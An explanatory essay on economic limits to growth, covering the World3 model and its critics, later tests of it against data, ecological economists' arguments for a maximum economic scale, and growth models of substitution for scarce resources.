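Doubling the resources in World3 makes the collapse worse, because industry grows bigger before anything stops it and then releases waste faster than the sink can absorb it. Of the model's runs, this one most clearly suggests that sinks, rather than sources, may limit growth. In the 2004 version, the resulting damage to soils brings the economy down, according to the notes to an open-source edition, OpenModelica's *SystemDynamics.WorldDynamics.World3.Scenario_3*.

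*The Limits to Growth* models every new technology in its 1972 runs as a one-off improvement, which can only postpone a limit while output keeps growing. If pollution per unit of output is cut to a quarter, for example, 4% growth brings total pollution back to its original level in about 35 years. The runs therefore cannot show what happens if technology keeps improving.

The 2004 version partly addresses this with a scenario in which pollution control can cut pollution per unit of industrial output by up to 4% a year from 2002. People live better for longer, but food production eventually declines and draws so much capital out of industry that the economy still collapses.

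To avoid collapse in the model, Meadows and colleagues had to stop the reinforcing loops directly. In their stabilised run, births equal deaths from 1975, and industrial investment only replaces worn-out capital from 1990. Per unit of output, industry uses a quarter as much material and emits a quarter as much pollution. It also makes equipment that lasts longer. People spend more on health and education, and farmers put more effort into protecting soil. Income settles at about $1,800 a head, three times the world average at the time and half the American average.

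The model's outcome depends heavily on when policies to limit growth begin. In a milder version, policies that start in 1975 make population and capital level off gradually. When the same policies are delayed until 2000, the simulated world uses as many resources in those 25 years as it would otherwise have used in the 125 years to 2100, and shortages of food and materials follow before 2100.

Meadows and colleagues wrote that in the stabilised world, activities that need few irreplaceable resources and do little environmental damage, such as education, music and basic research, could grow indefinitely. They meant to limit population and physical capital, and World3 does not calculate GDP.

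### What Nordhaus objected to

In his 1973 paper *World Dynamics: Measurement without Data*, William Nordhaus attacked the book in which Forrester had published World2, an earlier and simpler model of this kind. He complained that Forrester had not estimated the equations from data, and had left out technical progress and the replacement of scarce inputs by plentiful ones. The chemist Ugo Bardi argues that the attack in effect included *The Limits to Growth*.

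Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had misunderstood the model and misused the data. Nordhaus had compared Forrester's link between living standards and births with figures from real countries, but those countries also differed in food and crowding, which affect births separately in the model.

When the Limits team published an update in 1992, Nordhaus criticized the model again. The new version allowed industry to invest in pollution control, but it still ruled out continuing technical progress, which Nordhaus thought inconsistent with the history of capitalism. It also had no prices to steer people away from scarce resources. The lack of prices matters less than it may seem, because Nordhaus accepted that prices can only signal scarcity. If nothing can replace an essential resource, even a perfect market will not prevent decline.

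Whether technical progress continues matters far more. Nordhaus showed in a simple growth model that steady technical progress of about a quarter of a percent a year was enough to overcome the drag from land and resources. In that model, living standards rise forever if progress is just above the critical rate, but fall until society dies out if it is just below.

This result and the claim by Meadows and colleagues that even rather large changes in the numbers would leave the pattern of growth and collapse intact can both be right. Changing the numbers inside World3 usually does not prevent collapse, because the feedback loops stay the same. Adding a source of growth that never runs out changes the model's structure, which can change the outcome completely. The dispute is therefore about which structure resembles the world, and more runs of World3 cannot settle it.

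Nordhaus also ridiculed the 1992 book's recommendation that the world aim for industrial output of $350 per person a year, which the book compared to the material comfort of Europe in 1990. Average income in rich countries was then about $20,000. Dennis Meadows replied that the figure meant consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus calculated that this would correspond to an income of about $1,900 in 1990, still about a tenth of the rich-country average. The exchange shows how hard it is to translate the model's quantities into ordinary economic statistics.

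According to Nordhaus's summary, the 1992 baseline projected that food per person would peak in 1994 and then fall by 40% over three decades, but food per person is higher today than in 1994. The baseline also projected that industrial output per person would peak around 2010 and fall to about 5% of its peak by 2100, but industrial output per person kept growing after 2010.

The Limits team anticipated this sort of criticism in 1972. They wrote that their graphs were not exact predictions for any particular year, and that the timing of events was not meaningful. They compared the model to a theory of a ball thrown into the air, where one can know that the ball will come down without knowing when or where. They also argued that politicians already rely on mental models, which are based on the same poor information but are harder to criticise because nobody writes them down.

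That is a better reason to build such models than to trust them. We can predict that the ball will fall because gravity is well tested, but nobody has tested World3's assumptions about pollution and depletion nearly as well. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a critique published by RAND, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and Meadows had generally overstated their case for using the model to guide policy.

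### Tests against the data

In the best-known early test, *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality* (2008), the physicist Graham Turner compared data from 1970–2000 with three of the 1972 scenarios, using atmospheric carbon dioxide as a proxy for persistent pollution. Turner also rejected a popular claim that the book had predicted collapse before 2000. In the standard run, collapse comes around the middle of this century.

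Turner found that the data matched the main features of the standard run, but not the runs with comprehensive technology or a stabilised world. Those two runs assume sweeping changes in 1975 that governments never made, so the comparison showed that the world had carried on much as before, not that the rest of the standard run will happen.

Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, found that the standard run still aligned well with updated figures. In that run, industrial output per person starts to fall sharply around 2015. World output per person has kept rising since then, except in the pandemic year of 2020. The run also has population peaking at about 7 billion in 2030, but actual population already exceeds 8 billion. If the world is following the standard run, the downturn is coming later than the run projected.

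In *Update to limits to growth* (2020), Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four scenarios from the 2004 version. The stabilised world fitted worst. The two that fitted best were one with twice the resources, in which pollution causes a collapse, and one with rapid technical progress, in which output declines much more mildly. Growth stops within a few decades in both, and the data up to 2020 did not show which was more likely.

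Arjuna Nebel and colleagues went further in *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), using a computer to repeatedly adjust the 2004 model's parameters to fit the historical record more closely. The model still produced overshoot and collapse, even with large changes to the pollution delay and the lifetime of industrial capital, though most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later. This supports the 1972 claim that the pattern depends little on exact numbers, but it doesn't test the model's feedback loops, which Nebel and colleagues kept.

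The newest recalibration, from June 2026, is the most informative about sinks. Costa-Alves and colleagues rewrote World3 so that a computer could calculate how each parameter affects the fit, then tuned 54 parameters at once to 22 data series from 1960 to 2020. Fourteen of the series describe population, so population counts most in the overall score. The recalibrated model matched the record for total population and life expectancy to within about 5 or 6%.

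Of World3's sectors, pollution matched the historical record least well. Like Turner, Costa-Alves and colleagues measured pollution by carbon dioxide, although pollution in World3 represents toxic chemicals. The model could reproduce the rise in carbon dioxide but not the way the ocean and land take it up. How well the model fits carbon dioxide data is therefore only weak evidence for or against its toxic-pollution sector.

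They also found a large error in industry. Real output per person grew faster after 2000 than in the tuned model, and they attributed this to the model's lack of rising productivity, an omission Nordhaus had criticised. They had to leave resources out of the fit because World3's stock can only shrink, whereas proved reserves grew as companies discovered more than they extracted.

They also used the tuned model to search for the best ways to divide industrial output among farming, services, consumption and new factories. All the best plans invested less in industry than the standard run. A compromise plan achieved about half the possible reduction in humanity's ecological footprint while keeping more than nine-tenths of the welfare. No plan stopped the decline in resources.

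### Why a good fit says little about collapse

All these tests use data from a period of growth, when the reinforcing loops dominate the balancing ones. In World3, extraction takes 5% of industrial capital whether 100% or 60% of resources remain. So until resources fall below 60%, an economy headed for collapse looks the same as one that will never run short. Likewise, pollution has almost no effect on lifespan until it exceeds ten times its 1970 level.

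Costa-Alves and colleagues could not use data for 1970–2020 to estimate how strongly pollution raises death rates, because pollution never reached the level at which the effect begins. Models with a weak or a strong link between pollution and death would have fitted the data equally well, but they would give very different forecasts for a world with twenty or fifty times the 1970 pollution.

Fitting the growth phase provides some evidence, because it rules out models that get population or industry badly wrong. The comparison could also have counted against World3 if its feedback loops had already begun to limit growth in ways the data contradicted. But if supporters dismiss a missed peak as a matter of timing, they cannot treat close agreement with the data up to 2020 as strong confirmation.

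Researchers can learn more by measuring the balancing loops one at a time. They can check whether mining takes up a growing share of capital, how much pollution damages farmland, and how quickly industry cuts its waste per unit of output. These are easier to observe than the future of the world, and each could show trouble decades before output fell.

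## Why do ecological economists say the economy has a maximum scale?

In the World3 model, the limits to growth come from feedback loops that nobody has tested well. Ecological economists, who study the economy as part of a larger ecosystem, reach a similar conclusion without a simulation. They argue that the economy can't grow forever because the ecosystem that contains it doesn't grow. It is harder to show that a limit on physical flows also limits GDP.

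### A closed Earth

Kenneth Boulding, an economist at the University of Michigan, compared two kinds of economy in *Economics of the Coming Spaceship Earth* (1966). In a "cowboy" economy people can always move on to new land, so they measure success by throughput, or how much they produce and consume. In a "spaceman" economy they have no unlimited reservoirs to take from or to pollute, so they should want as little throughput as possible and judge success by the state of what they already have, including their own bodies and minds. Boulding thought being well fed mattered more than eating, and that people would be better off if houses never wore out, even though builders would produce less.

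Six years before *The Limits to Growth*, Boulding noticed that pollution was causing trouble sooner than resource exhaustion was. He wrote that Los Angeles had "run out of air" and that Lake Erie had become a cesspool.

Boulding called gross national product (GNP), a close relative of GDP, a rough measure of throughput. But he also regarded knowledge as the key to economic development, and people generate most of their knowledge themselves.

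### What the entropy law rules out

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued for a stricter limit in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971). Entropy measures, roughly, how dispersed energy and matter are, and the second law of thermodynamics states that the total entropy of an isolated system never falls. A lump of coal can drive an engine because its energy is concentrated. After the coal burns, the same amount of energy still exists, but it is spread through the surroundings as mild warmth, which can't drive an engine.

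Georgescu-Roegen described all production as taking in ordered resources and returning dispersed waste. In his view, building a Cadillac uses up ordered resources that could have made a plough, and so reduces the number of people who can live in the future.

That is a good argument about a fixed stock such as coal, but the Earth is not an isolated system. It absorbs sunlight and sends the same amount of energy back to space as infrared radiation, which carries away about twenty times as much entropy as the sunlight brought in because the Earth is so much cooler than the Sun. Plants, weather and industry can therefore build up order on Earth without breaking the second law. Each year the Earth also receives thousands of times as much energy from sunlight as people use.

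Boulding and Georgescu-Roegen disagreed about the limits of recycling. Boulding thought there was no law of increasing entropy for materials, because people with enough energy can concentrate scattered materials, as they do when they extract magnesium from seawater. Georgescu-Roegen thought complete recycling was impossible however much energy people had, but physicists do not recognise this as a law.

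Separating one mole of a gas from air takes at least RT ln(1/x) of energy under the second law of thermodynamics, where R is the gas constant, T the temperature and x the gas's share of the air. For carbon dioxide at 428 parts per million, this comes to about 120 kilowatt-hours a tonne. At that minimum, removing a year's emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes would take about 3% of the energy people now use in a year. Today's capture machines need well over ten times the minimum.

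Herman Daly accepts that sunlight comes from outside the Earth, but points out in the encyclopedia article *Limits to growth* that this flow is finite and doesn't grow. That limits throughput, though the limit is distant. It limits GDP only if each dollar of GDP needs some minimum amount of energy or material.

In *Uneconomic Growth*, his speech accepting the Right Livelihood Award, Daly agreed that growth would still be worth having if it meant only adding more value to a constant throughput. "But that is not what happens," he said. Data from the twentieth century support him. In *Human Impact on the Biosphere*, part of a review of the economics of biodiversity for the British government, Dasgupta (2024) reports that industrial output rose 40-fold over the century, energy use 16-fold and fish catches 35-fold. Output therefore grew by about 3.7% a year, while output per unit of energy grew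 by about 0.9%.

But for most of that century, hardly anyone had to pay to use nature's sinks. Dasgupta (2026) blames the overuse of natural capital on its low price. The record is therefore a poor guide to how far firms could cut throughput if pollution were expensive.

Daly also answered economists who point out that farming, mining and similar industries make up only a small share of GDP. A skyscraper's foundation may be 5% of its height, he said, but nobody concludes that the foundation is unimportant. The comparison is an effective argument against the idea that the economy could do without nature, but it doesn't show how large an economy nature can support, which is what the two sides disagree about.

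### When growth costs more than it brings

Daly treats human bodies and the things people own as two populations that are always wearing out. Both need throughput just to stay the same size. If people own goods with a total mass M that last L years on average, they must replace M/L each year. If sources and sinks can sustain a flow of B a year, then

M ≤ BL.

So if goods last twice as long, the same throughput can maintain twice as many of them.

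The economy reaches its maximum scale when its throughput equals what sources can replenish and sinks can absorb. Daly thinks the best scale is smaller. People meet their most pressing wants first, so each addition to output brings less benefit than the last. They also use the best land and the richest ores first, so each addition costs more. Daly calls growth "uneconomic" once its extra costs exceed its extra benefits.

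Suppose that the benefit of output Y is ln Y and that the damage from pollution is k(aY)², where a is emissions per unit of output and k measures how harmful they are. Benefit minus damage is greatest at

Y = 1/(a√(2k)).

Beyond this output, growth makes people worse off. But if a falls by 2% a year, the best level of output rises by about 2% a year. Cleaner technology therefore raises Daly's optimum just as it raises the ceiling B/a.

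Daly said in the speech that the evidence did not support the belief that the benefits of growth still outweigh its harms. He and the theologian John Cobb had built an index of American welfare that subtracts pollution, resource depletion and other costs from consumption. The index per person stopped rising in the 1970s while GNP per person kept growing. That result depends heavily on the prices they chose for things nobody buys or sells, such as long-term damage to the climate.

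### Carrying capacity

Ecologists often model a limit with *logistic growth*. Let S be the size of a fish stock, r its growth rate when fish are few, and K the *carrying capacity*, the largest stock the water can support. Then

yearly growth of S = rS(1 − S/K).

A fish stock adds few fish when it is small, because it has few parents, or when it is crowded, because food runs short. Growth is fastest at half the carrying capacity K, where it equals rK/4 and r is the growth rate per fish in a very small stock. Fishers can take up to that much growth every year. If they keep taking more, the stock shrinks until the fish are gone.

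Vrizzi and O'Neill (2025), in *Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with frugal machine learning*, apply the same equation to nature as a whole. They set K at 1 and r at 1.5, so the largest sustainable take is 0.375. They also add a tipping point below which nature stops regenerating. They then used a computer to search for combinations of consumption and efficiency that kept both nature and people's welfare above chosen minimums. Only about 9% of the combinations did. One rule they found capped consumption at 0.381, very close to the equation's 0.375.

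In the model, trying to take too much also leaves people with less. If they try to take 0.42 a year, nature shrinks until it supplies only 0.33, less than they could have had by taking 0.37.

The carrying capacity for deer depends mainly on how many plants grow in their range. People can raise the carrying capacity for humans by inventing fertiliser, or lower it by eating more meat. *Economic Growth, Carrying Capacity, and the Environment*, a 1995 *Science* article by Arrow, Bolin and other economists and ecologists, concluded that a single number for human carrying capacity "would be meaningless", because nobody can know what people will invent or how other species will evolve.

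Arrow and colleagues still believed that limits exist, because the environmental resources on which all economic activity depends are finite and careless use can permanently reduce what people are able to produce. They suggested watching *resilience*, the size of the shock that an ecosystem can absorb before it flips into a different state, as when a clear lake turns murky with algae. They considered growth itself less important than which resources it uses and what waste it leaves. They therefore support the idea that the economy can become too large for the ecosystems it relies on, but not that anyone can calculate its maximum size once and for all.

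### Demand and regeneration

Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who was one of that group, later wrote this moving limit as a formula. Let N be world population, y income per person, and α (alpha) the output that people get from each unit of the biosphere's goods and services. Let G(S) be what the biosphere regenerates in a year when its stock is S. The *impact inequality* is

Ny/α > G(S).

The left side is what people demand from nature, and the right side is what it can supply year after year. While demand exceeds supply, the biosphere, S, shrinks. A smaller biosphere regenerates less, so the gap widens even if demand stays constant. The two sides are equal when N = αG(S)/y, which is the human carrying capacity and changes with technology and consumption.

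Demand includes both what people extract and the waste they leave for nature to deal with. Dasgupta gives each its own efficiency, α_X for sources and α_Z for sinks, so that

1/α = 1/α_X + 1/α_Z.

If extraction and waste are equal, eliminating all waste would only double α, because the economy would still have to extract as much as before. Solar panels, for example, reduce carbon emissions, but mining the metals for them often means clearing forest.

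Dasgupta takes the size of the gap from the Global Footprint Network, a research group that estimates how much land and sea people would need to meet their demands sustainably. It estimates demand at about 1.7 times supply. About 60% of this footprint is the forest needed to absorb carbon dioxide emissions. Without carbon the ratio would be about 0.7, so on this measure the whole overshoot comes from overfilling the carbon sink.

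Dasgupta estimates that, over recent decades, world output grew by 3.4% a year, efficiency (α) rose by 3.5% a year, and regeneration fell by 1.2% a year. If this is right, efficiency has kept pace with output, and the gap between demand and regeneration has widened because natural capital has shrunk. The estimates are rough because Dasgupta calculated α from the other figures, which cover different periods, and assumed that regeneration falls in proportion to natural capital.

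Dasgupta also asked how fast α would have to rise to close the gap in ten years. If output grows at 3.4% a year and regeneration keeps falling as before, α would have to rise by 10% a year. Even with constant output and almost no further decline in nature, it would have to rise by 5.5% a year, well above the past rate.

Holding technology fixed, Dasgupta (2024) estimated in *How Many People Can Earth Support in Comfort?* that about 3.3 billion people could live sustainably on $20,000 a year each, although redoing the arithmetic gives 3.1 billion. Nine billion people could have about $11,800 each. Dasgupta presented these figures more as a sign of how quickly people have overstrained nature than as a recommendation, and acknowledged that better technology could raise them a great deal, especially if people had to pay for using nature.

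### Does efficiency have a ceiling?

If α and the biosphere's regeneration each have a maximum, output can never exceed the product of the two maximums. Dasgupta argues that α has a maximum by analogy with engines. Just as no engine can turn heat into work with perfect efficiency, he argues, people can never process their waste so completely that it makes no demand on nature, because they would then be free of nature altogether.

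This doesn't quite establish a ceiling on GDP, because the demand per dollar could halve every thirty years forever without reaching zero, and α would then grow without limit. A ceiling requires a fixed minimum demand per dollar. The engine comparison doesn't show that one exists, because engine efficiency is a ratio of two amounts of energy, while α is a ratio of dollars to a physical quantity.

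Dasgupta also argues that an economy of ideas uses more material than it seems to. Small electronic devices contain materials, and people who earn money from software spend some of it on cars and houses. The world uses about 90 billion tonnes of raw materials a year, but could sustainably use perhaps 50 billion. The OECD estimates that use would reach about 180 billion tonnes by 2060 if ten billion people had the present average income of its member countries. These are reasons to expect α to rise slowly, but they do not show that it has a ceiling.

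The size of the ceiling matters as much as its existence because it determines how long growth can last. Suppose demand is now 1.7 times supply, regeneration holds steady, and α can reach ten times its present level. Output could then settle at about six times today's level, which the economy would reach in about 60 years at 3% growth. If α could reach a hundred times its present level, growth at the same rate could last about 138 years.

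If α has no ceiling, output can grow forever on a finite biosphere once demand equals supply, provided that α keeps rising at least as fast as output. The difficulty is reaching that balance. If demand is 1.7 times supply and α rises one percentage point faster than output, closing the gap takes about 53 years, assuming nature regenerates as much at the end as it does now. It would take longer in practice, because demand would exceed supply throughout and nature would regenerate less. Dasgupta points out that the biosphere might flip into an uninhabitable state before a weightless economy arrives. This argument is stronger than the argument that α has a ceiling, since it holds whether or not there is one.

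### Economies without growth

Daly sets out his alternative, a *steady-state economy*, in the Architectural League's *From a Failed-Growth Economy to a Steady-State Economy*. Such an economy maintains a constant, sufficient stock of wealth and people for a long time. It differs from a recession, in which an economy built for growth fails to grow. Daly thought the level of wealth the biosphere can sustain might well be below the present one. His policies include taxes on resource use, limits on inequality and measures to slow population growth.

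Post-growth economists put less weight on keeping the economy at a constant size. They want governments to aim to meet people's needs within environmental limits, whatever happens to GDP. Vrizzi and O'Neill describe the "Doughnut", a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth, in which resource use must be high enough to meet basic needs but low enough to stay within the planetary boundaries. Economists therefore use newer models such as COMPASS to judge policies by many social and environmental thresholds instead of by GDP.

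Debt with interest does not by itself make growth necessary in a capitalist economy, though this is a common worry. Borrowers owe more than they borrowed, but lenders can spend the interest they receive, and borrowers can then earn it back. Most modellers who have tested whether a capitalist economy can survive without growth found a workable zero-growth equilibrium, although Mathias Binswanger did not in 2009.

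*Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model* is a more detailed test, simulating individual households, firms and banks. In some runs labour productivity grew by 2% a year on average, and in others it didn't grow. Without growth, unemployment was lower, GDP was less volatile, and workers received a larger share of income. But inflation was higher, large firms took more of the market, crises were more frequent and severe, and more firms failed during them.

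The model has no government and no environment, so it cannot show whether zero growth would reduce the load on pollution sinks. It also stops growth by stopping productivity growth, whereas most post-growth economists expect technology to keep improving. If productivity rises by 2% a year and output stays constant, the work needed halves in about 35 years. People would have to work shorter hours, or many would lose their jobs.

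The main objection to these proposals is that stopping growth would greatly reduce incomes and solve only part of the problem, because an economy that stops growing still pollutes every year. For an even chance of staying below 2°C of warming, emissions per dollar of output would have to fall by 7.1% a year with 3% growth, or by 4.1% a year with no growth. After 25 years without growth, people would have less than half the income they would otherwise have had.

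Poor countries would lose the most from a worldwide halt to growth. By Dasgupta's figures, the 1.5 billion people in OECD countries receive about half of world income, roughly $40,000 each, while the other 6.3 billion average about $9,500. If world output stopped growing, poorer people could gain only what richer people gave up, and equal shares would cut the average OECD resident's income by more than 60%. Many post-growth economists therefore want only rich countries to stop growing. But if the rest of the world kept growing at 3% a year, world output would still rise by 1.5% a year at first, and faster later.

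Redistribution could also raise pollution. Dasgupta finds that a country's footprint rises less than proportionally with its income. Other things being equal, moving a dollar from a rich country to a poor one would therefore increase the world's total demand on the biosphere.

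## How can substitution let growth outlast a scarce resource?

While Daly and Dasgupta asked how much the economy can take from nature, most growth economists who took up the problem in the 1970s asked what people could use in its place. A builder short of timber can use steel, and a power station barred from polluting the air can install a filter. If such substitutes work well enough, output can keep growing while nature's contribution stays fixed or even shrinks.

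### How easily one input replaces another

The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. The economist Joseph Stiglitz explains it through prices in a chapter of *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (Smith, 1979). If timber becomes 1% more expensive relative to steel and builders respond by using 1% less timber for each tonne of steel, σ is 1. If they can't change the mix at all, σ is 0, and if they give up timber altogether, σ is infinite.

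Let K be made capital, such as machines and buildings, and N a natural input, such as ore or the yearly capacity of a sink. With a constant σ and a weight of 0.9 on capital, output is

Y = [0.9K^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.1N^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

As σ approaches 1, this becomes Y = K^0.9 × N^0.1, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas function. The table shows output when N stays at 1 and capital grows.

| Capital K | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
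|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 63 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 501 | 816 |

At σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(0.9/K + 0.1/N). More capital shrinks 0.9/K towards zero but leaves 0.1/N unchanged, so output never passes 10. At σ = 1 or above, output has no upper limit.

When σ is below 1, the ceiling rises steeply with σ. In this example it is 10^(σ/(1−σ)), or about 2 at σ = 0.25, 10 at σ = 0.5 and 10,000 at σ = 0.8. At 3% growth, output would take about 310 years to rise 10,000-fold. So even firm evidence that σ is below 1 would leave open whether the limit matters this century or only in about 300 years.

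The lack of a ceiling on output also doesn't guarantee steady growth. At σ = 1, multiplying capital by ten multiplies output by only about eight, so a society that reinvests a fixed share of its output grows more and more slowly. At σ = 2, output per unit of capital levels off at about 0.81 as capital accumulates, so capital alone can sustain growth.

### Making nature go further

Technology can also make each unit of the natural input more useful, as when engineers get more light from a kilowatt-hour or farmers grow more wheat on a hectare. Let q measure this usefulness, starting at 1, so that qN replaces N in the formula. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling on output is then 10qN. If q stops rising at 5, output can never pass 50 when N = 1.

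Better machines don't help in the long run, because they only add to the capital side. If capital grows by 3% a year and q by 1%, then at σ = 0.5 output growth starts at 2.8% a year, falls to 2% after about 110 years, and keeps slowing towards 1%. For any σ below 1, endless growth therefore requires q to improve for ever. For a sink, q is the inverse of emissions intensity, so emissions intensity must keep falling, with no floor above zero.

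Nordhaus's finding that technical progress of 0.25% a year could overcome the drag from land and resources also depends on σ. He assumed σ = 1, which fixes the shares of income going to land and to resources at a tenth each. If σ is below 1 and resources grow scarce, the resource share rises towards 100%. With the same population growth of 1% a year and fall in resource use of 0.5% a year, the progress needed then rises towards 1.5% a year. Nordhaus put the historical rate in rich countries at 1 to 2%.

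Income shares also give a rough test of σ. In the example with σ = 0.5, the owners of N earn 10% of income at first, 53% once capital has grown tenfold and 92% once it has grown a hundredfold. Stiglitz observes in Smith's volume that land's share of income instead fell, from as much as half to much less, although far more people now live off each hectare. Prices point in the same direction. Nordhaus found that over about a century the prices of copper, iron ore, lead and zinc in the United States fell relative to wages by 1.6 to 2.4% a year, though most of the fall came before 1970 and timber became more expensive.

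These figures can't separate easy substitution from fast improvement in q. Stiglitz also warned that σ may change as a resource runs short, so substitution that is easy today could become very hard when little is left, or the reverse. The figures cover only things that people buy and sell, so they miss sinks without owners, which earn no income however scarce they become.

### Living off a stock that runs down

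A river or a forest can supply the same amount every year. Oil and ore come from finite stocks, so an economy can keep using them forever only by using less and less each year. In 1974 *The Review of Economic Studies* published several papers on whether people could maintain their consumption as resource use fell. Stiglitz named three forces that could help them: technical change, the replacement of resources by capital, and returns to scale, meaning that larger economies may produce more from the same inputs per head.

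Robert Solow of MIT, who had built the standard model of economic growth in the 1950s, wrote another of the papers. He took up the subject after being, in his words, "suckered into reading" *The Limits to Growth* (Couix 2019, *Natural Resources in the Theory of Production*).

If σ is above 1, production can continue without the resource, so the economy can survive running out of it. If σ is below 1, each tonne can yield only a limited amount of output, however much capital people add. A finite stock then yields a finite total output, and consumption must eventually fall. Solow studied the case in between, σ = 1, with a constant population and no technical progress. He proved that people could maintain a constant level of consumption forever if and only if capital's share of income was larger than the resource's share.

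Suppose capital is worth three years' output, its share of income is 20%, and the resource's share is 10%. Because capital's share is twice the resource's, doubling capital lets resource use fall to a quarter without any loss of output. If people invest 10% of output each year, capital doubles after 30 years and triples after 60, so resource use can fall to a quarter and then a ninth of its starting level. Over all future time, total resource use then equals only 30 years of use at the starting rate.

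With equal shares, use would fall only to a half and then a third, and the total would grow beyond any finite stock.

The 10% that people invest in this example equals what the resource's owners earn. In 1977, the economist John Hartwick turned this into a rule. If a society invests all the rent from its exhaustible resources in made capital, consumption can stay constant. *Rent* here means the price of the resource minus the cost of extracting it. The same idea underlies *weak sustainability*, which requires that total capital, natural and made together, does not fall.

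Solow's result is fragile because he assumed that capital never wears out. Cheviakov and Hartwick (2009) stress how much a constant rate of decay undermines results of this kind. If capital lasts 14 years on average, as in World3, replacing it takes all output once capital is worth 14 years' output. In the example, this happens before capital has grown fivefold. Capital then can't grow any further, so resource use can't keep falling and the resource stock runs out.

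Technical progress can sustain consumption when capital accumulation alone cannot. Stiglitz modelled a growing population and improving technology, still with σ = 1. In his model, consumption per head can hold steady if the rate of technical progress divided by the resource's share of income is at least the rate of population growth. If that share is 10% and population grows by 1% a year, technical progress of 0.1% a year is enough.

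Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, in the same issue, modelled what a society would choose if it gave less weight to well-being further in the future. Without technical progress, such a society lets consumption decline towards zero even if it could have kept it constant for ever, because the early generations save too little to make up for the resource they use. According to Couix, when society chooses this way in Stiglitz's model, consumption per head grows in the long run only if technical progress, again divided by the resource's share, exceeds the rate at which people discount the future. With a discount rate of 3% and a share of 10%, progress would have to exceed 0.3% a year.

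A carbon budget is also an exhaustible stock, so the 1974 results apply to it as they do to oil. The budget for an even chance of staying below 2°C equals about 24 years of emissions at today's rate. The owner of an oilfield has a reason to save some oil for later, when the price will be higher, but nobody owns the carbon budget, so nobody holds any of it back. There is also no rent to invest unless governments charge for emissions.

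### The cook and the cake

Commenting on Stiglitz's chapter in Smith's volume, Georgescu-Roegen declared himself "entirely out of sympathy" with the whole approach. He distinguished the materials that flow through production from the capital and labour that work on them. A better saw wastes less wood, but no number of saws will replace the wood in a table. He also argued that building up capital would itself use up the resource. This second argument fails as it stands because, as Couix points out, capital in Solow's model already comes out of output that the resource helped to make, and resource use can still fall towards zero.

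Daly, a former student of Georgescu-Roegen, revived the argument in 1997 in the journal *Ecological Economics*. He wrote that in Solow's and Stiglitz's models, a cook could bake a cake a thousand times bigger from the same ingredients by stirring faster and using bigger bowls and ovens. That breaks the law of conservation of mass, since a cake can't weigh more than what goes into it. *Answering Georgescu-Roegen* (Costanza 1997) explains that the journal gave Solow and Stiglitz the chance to answer because Daly's paper was almost a direct challenge to them.

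Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, agreed that a pound of aluminium will always contain a pound of aluminium. But a drinks can needed far less of it than a few years earlier, and a pocket calculator weighing a few ounces had replaced heavy calculating machines. He argued that output is the value of the services that goods provide, which is not tied to a fixed weight of material. He also said that the models were meant for the next 50 to 60 years, and that although economists write them as if they ran to infinity, "no one takes these limits seriously".

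Solow thought the entropy law had no practical importance for modelling "a brief instant of time in a small corner of the universe". He saw the essential question as whether renewable resources could replace exhaustible ones. Couix objects that the 1974 models contain no renewable resource. In 2009 Solow wrote that it was more sensible to think about switching to solar, wind and similar energy than about making a finite stock last for ever.

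Stiglitz had limited his argument to the near future before several critics dismissed his 50-to-60-year horizon as an excuse invented for the occasion. In his 1979 chapter, he wrote that continued exponential growth was impossible and that he was concerned with the more immediate future, and Georgescu-Roegen attacked him for it at the time. Still, models that apply for only 60 years can't show that growth can go on indefinitely, whatever their equations imply about the infinite future.

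Daly's cake is a sound objection to using a Cobb–Douglas function for any single product, but it is weaker against a whole economy, because people can buy fewer cakes and more of something else. Stiglitz had argued in 1979 that even if no industry can replace resources with capital, spending can move to the industries that use the fewest resources. This shift ends once spending has moved, so endless growth would need a constant supply of new goods that use even less.

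Georgescu-Roegen conceded an important point about sinks when he accepted that more capital can reduce waste. When a sink is full, the economy has to cut waste, and capital can help do that even though it can't replace the wood in a table.

### How much limits slow growth

In 1992, Nordhaus estimated how much limited resources would slow world economic growth between 1980 and 2050. He compared the economy's expected path with an imaginary one in which fuels, minerals and land stayed available without limit at current prices, and called the difference a drag on growth.

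| Cause of the drag | Output lost by 2050 | Growth lost each year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy fuels | 10.3% | 0.155 |
| Other minerals | 2.0% | 0.029 |
| Land | 3.6% | 0.052 |
| Greenhouse warming | 2.0% | 0.029 |
| Local pollution | 3.0% | 0.044 |
| All together | 19.4% | 0.309 |

Growth in output per head would slow from 1.6% to about 1.3% a year. Three-quarters of the slowdown comes from limited natural resources and a quarter from limited pollution sinks.

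Nordhaus's estimates for sources rest on fairly detailed work. He had built a model of the energy industry, and he and his colleagues had studied copper closely before extending the result to other minerals. For land, he multiplied its share of income by economic growth. He added nothing for entropy, because the cost of scarce fuels already includes it.

The estimates for sinks are closer to guesses. Nordhaus assumed that greenhouse gases would reach the equivalent of doubled carbon dioxide by about 2050. He put the cost of the warming, or of policies to slow it, at 0 to 2% of income, and the cost of stopping most of it at 1 to 5%. He chose 2% as a compromise. For other pollution, he started from the 2.1% of national output that Americans spent on pollution control in 1990 and assumed that controls would take an extra 3% of output by 2050. He left out tropical deforestation and the loss of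 species. He called all the figures extremely tentative.

The conclusion can hold despite a large error in any one of these estimates. If warming reduced output by 20% by 2050 instead of 2%, the total drag would roughly double to 0.6 points, and output per head would still grow by about 1% a year. But the method assumes that scarcity raises costs gradually, so it can't account for a threshold beyond which a sink fails. It also stops in 2050, and the drag keeps growing after that if σ is below 1.

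### Three replacements that worked

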